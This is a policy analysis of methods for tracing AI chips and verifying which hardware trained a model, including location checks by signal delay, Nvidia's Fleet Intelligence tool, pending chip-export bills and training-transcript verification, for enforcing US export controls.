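Serial numbers are the most direct way to trace a physical chip in a data centre back to its sale. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could follow a random sample of chips through purchase orders, licences, air waybills and warehouse logs. They rate this as only slightly effective on its own, because smugglers forge documents and the chips pass through many small resellers. American records also mostly show what a company has received over time, and the general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory of what is on site now.

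On-site inspections are much better evidence, but they are expensive and inspectors can be deceived. In the Supermicro-linked case, one defendant allegedly put out replica servers and posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and testing that the machines work. An inspector can also verify a running chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, which is harder to fake than a sticker.

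They also propose something cheaper, which is to ask the owner to send back a few chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, then return them after a check. Megaspeed makes a good example. Nvidia's first audit found about 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. If the other 50,000 had gone to China, the chance that ten random requests would all hit chips still on hand is:

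(86,000 / 136,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

A chip waiting in a warehouse could be sent back as easily as one in use, so the test would also have checked Nvidia's later explanation. Owners can reasonably complain about the interruption, but they already have to replace chips that break. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

### Tracing the customer

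If the chips were rented, the important records are the cloud company's contracts, bills and logs. Will DePue's best estimate is that pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 3.4 million hours of Blackwell time. A bill for that much time over two or three months, ending shortly before V4-Pro's release, would be strong evidence that the customer trained V4-Pro there. But the bill alone wouldn't identify the model, and the customer of record may be a shell company, so investigators would also want to know who paid and who logged in.

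Nvidia has begun to collect part of this information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia wants neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips to them. Nvidia hasn't published the requirement. Such a list would help BIS show what an operator knew, but it describes planned use, and an operator can add a tenant later. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the capacity that cloud companies actually provide. They describe this as a new, fairly invasive mechanism of medium effectiveness.

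The lists are commercially sensitive because they show who is building what, and a cloud company might not want its main supplier to have them. Independent auditors could read the records and report only suspected violations. Avellar and Grunewald favour having BIS accredit such auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

### Power, network traffic and insiders

Electricity use can show that a site is too small or too large to match its owner's account. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so a cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 chips would need roughly 3.5 to 4.5 megawatts before cooling. If a company says it runs 20,000 such chips but its meter shows 4 megawatts, most of them are switched off or somewhere else. The pattern of use over time also helps a little to distinguish training, which keeps chips busy day and night for weeks, from serving users, whose demand usually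 rises and falls. But meter readings can't show who the customer is, or whether the chips are Blackwells or a larger number of older ones.

Network records can show that a tenant connects from Shenzhen, or that several terabytes left the site just before a model came out. But encryption hides what the files contain, and a tenant can route the connection through another country.

Insiders can often provide evidence that measurements can't, above all about what people knew. An engineer could say which cluster ran the job, and an accountant could explain why a Singapore company with no staff was paying for it. The anonymous sources who spoke about DeepSeek and Moonshot may have been insiders. Their accounts would be much stronger evidence if backed by messages, invoices or training logs, and in a criminal trial the sources would normally have to testify and face cross-examination.

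### Chips that report their location

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

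Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre. If the round trip between a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip takes no more than 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. For a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

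A long response time is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a short one. The chip's owner can always slow its responses, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, but can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A quick response measured from Malaysia is therefore good evidence that the chip is there, while a slow one may mean that the chip is in China, that the network is congested, or that the signal was deliberately sent by a longer route.

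Estimates of how precisely a chip can be located vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the precision at about 20 miles at best. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles. Precision depends heavily on the number of landmarks nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports 79 kilometres for a B200 with many landmarks and 298 kilometres for an older chip with fewer.

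Any of these figures is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell apart two neighbouring data centres, or Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru just across the strait. A location check also doesn't identify who is using a chip, so if a Chinese lab rents a cluster in Malaysia, every chip in it passes. These checks could therefore do a lot to expose smuggling, but they can help with rentals only indirectly, by confirming which data centre's records an investigator should ask for.

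### Nvidia's software

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It is free, and its use was voluntary until recently. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

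It already monitors more than 100,000 chips, though Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than that. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and no list of the chips it covers. Nvidia supports the signed identity checks only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin systems, not on Hopper. However, researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary version of the delay check on H100s, which are Hopper chips.

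The requirement also does not reach a dealer who has already taken a server apart. The software works only if someone installs it and keeps it connected, which a smuggler won't do. A missing report would be a useful lead if BIS had a register showing that the chip should be running in Bangkok. Without a register, nobody would notice that a particular chip had never sent a report.

### The bills in Congress

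The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose a periodic audit or inventory instead of a location check. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. Both are fair points about the text, though the department could use its discretion to demand surprise inspections.

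By December 2026 the act was one of three chip bills attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also address remote access, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The MATCH Act covers chip-making equipment. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators released the text on 8 December and that the House Rules Committee was due to take it up the next day, before final votes in both chambers. None of the three bills was law on 9 December, although Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days.

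The Blackwell ban would make one part of the proof easier, since an investigator would hardly need to ask whether a Blackwell shipped to China during those 18 months had a licence. The ban would not help prove a violation for the models that DePue has already matched to Blackwell, because their developers got the chips under earlier rules.

### Objections to tracking chips

Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's decision to require foreign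 neoclouds to use its own tool makes the industry's claim hard to defend, at least for Nvidia's newest chips.

Cost is a weak objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the top figure is 0.5% of the reported hardware cost of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. The burden on honest customers is a more serious objection. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that properly screened customers there already face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rules. He said he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

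Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the text "explicitly forbids" such things. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch or similar mechanism. It doesn't ban one. A better reply is that a location check needs only a signed answer to a random number, and the landmark never receives the customer's data or gains any control over the chip. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because any new software that answers outside messages could contain a flaw.

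Evasion is the hardest problem. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private high-speed lines to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take over a landmark. A private line works only against a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds. A verifier can assume the fastest possible signal instead, but this widens the area where the chip could be. Stealing a chip's stored key is more dangerous, because a thief could then have a machine in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

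Supporters don't claim that any of these checks is foolproof. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive, and that BIS should combine several, using cheap location checks to decide when to inspect. That seems right as enforcement policy, but a chip's failure to respond to a location check is only a reason to inspect, not proof of a violation.

### Re-running part of the training

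Complete records of the chips might still leave some doubt about whether those chips trained a particular model. A lab could remove much of this doubt by keeping a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved during training (checkpoints). A verifier would load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether the resulting weights are nearly the same.

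*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a version that needs less computation. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, and a verifier that repeats only some segments could miss the false ones. The method therefore uses a side effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a batch of text, it predicts that text unusually well compared with text it hasn't seen, and the advantage then fades. If the developer has invented a checkpoint or swapped the data, the advantage doesn't appear where it should. A verifier can check every segment for this using a small sample, and fully re-run only suspicious ones.

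They also required the developer to derive the random seed from the training data. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could choose starting weights close to those of the finished model and fabricate a short training run between them.

The tests added as little as 1.3% to the original run's compute. For V4-Pro's pretraining, that would be about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 100 B200s running for two and a half weeks. Nobody has shown that the method works at that scale. Choi and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and other small models, and they call it an opening proposal without provable guarantees.

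In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh improved on parts of the 2023 method. They noted that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which takes up a growing share of training, and that models may not always show the temporary advantage. Their scheme addresses the rounding differences between types of GPU, which make two training runs drift apart. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds regularly and records which way it rounded in close cases, so an auditor with a different GPU can reproduce the weights exactly. If the results differ, the two sides compare short digital summaries of their checkpoints, halving the disputed stretch of training each time. V4-Pro's 350,000 or so rounds of training would take only about 19 comparisons. So far the method has worked on models of up to 117 million parameters.

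The rounding differences are useful for export controls. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) predicted every bit of a small language model's calculations on several Nvidia chips, using only software on an ordinary processor. Cankaya argues that the rounding errors identify the hardware and software behind an output. The work covers only running a model. If it extended to training, an auditor with a transcript could test segments from the middle of a training run, which would show whether a lab that started on Blackwells had stayed on them.

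All of this needs the developer's help, because outsiders have neither the training data nor the checkpoints. The developer also has to trust the verifier with its most valuable secrets. A lab that had broken the rules would refuse, and the US government can't compel a company in Hangzhou to hand over its files. Refusal proves little, since an innocent lab would also hesitate to give its training data to an American auditor.

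Transcripts could work better as a condition agreed in advance. BIS could require them when it licenses H200s or a large foreign rental, and a lab that later failed to produce one would have broken the terms of the licence. A lab could also volunteer one to clear its name, for example by showing that it had trained on Hopper chips throughout. It would still need invoices to show where it got the chips.
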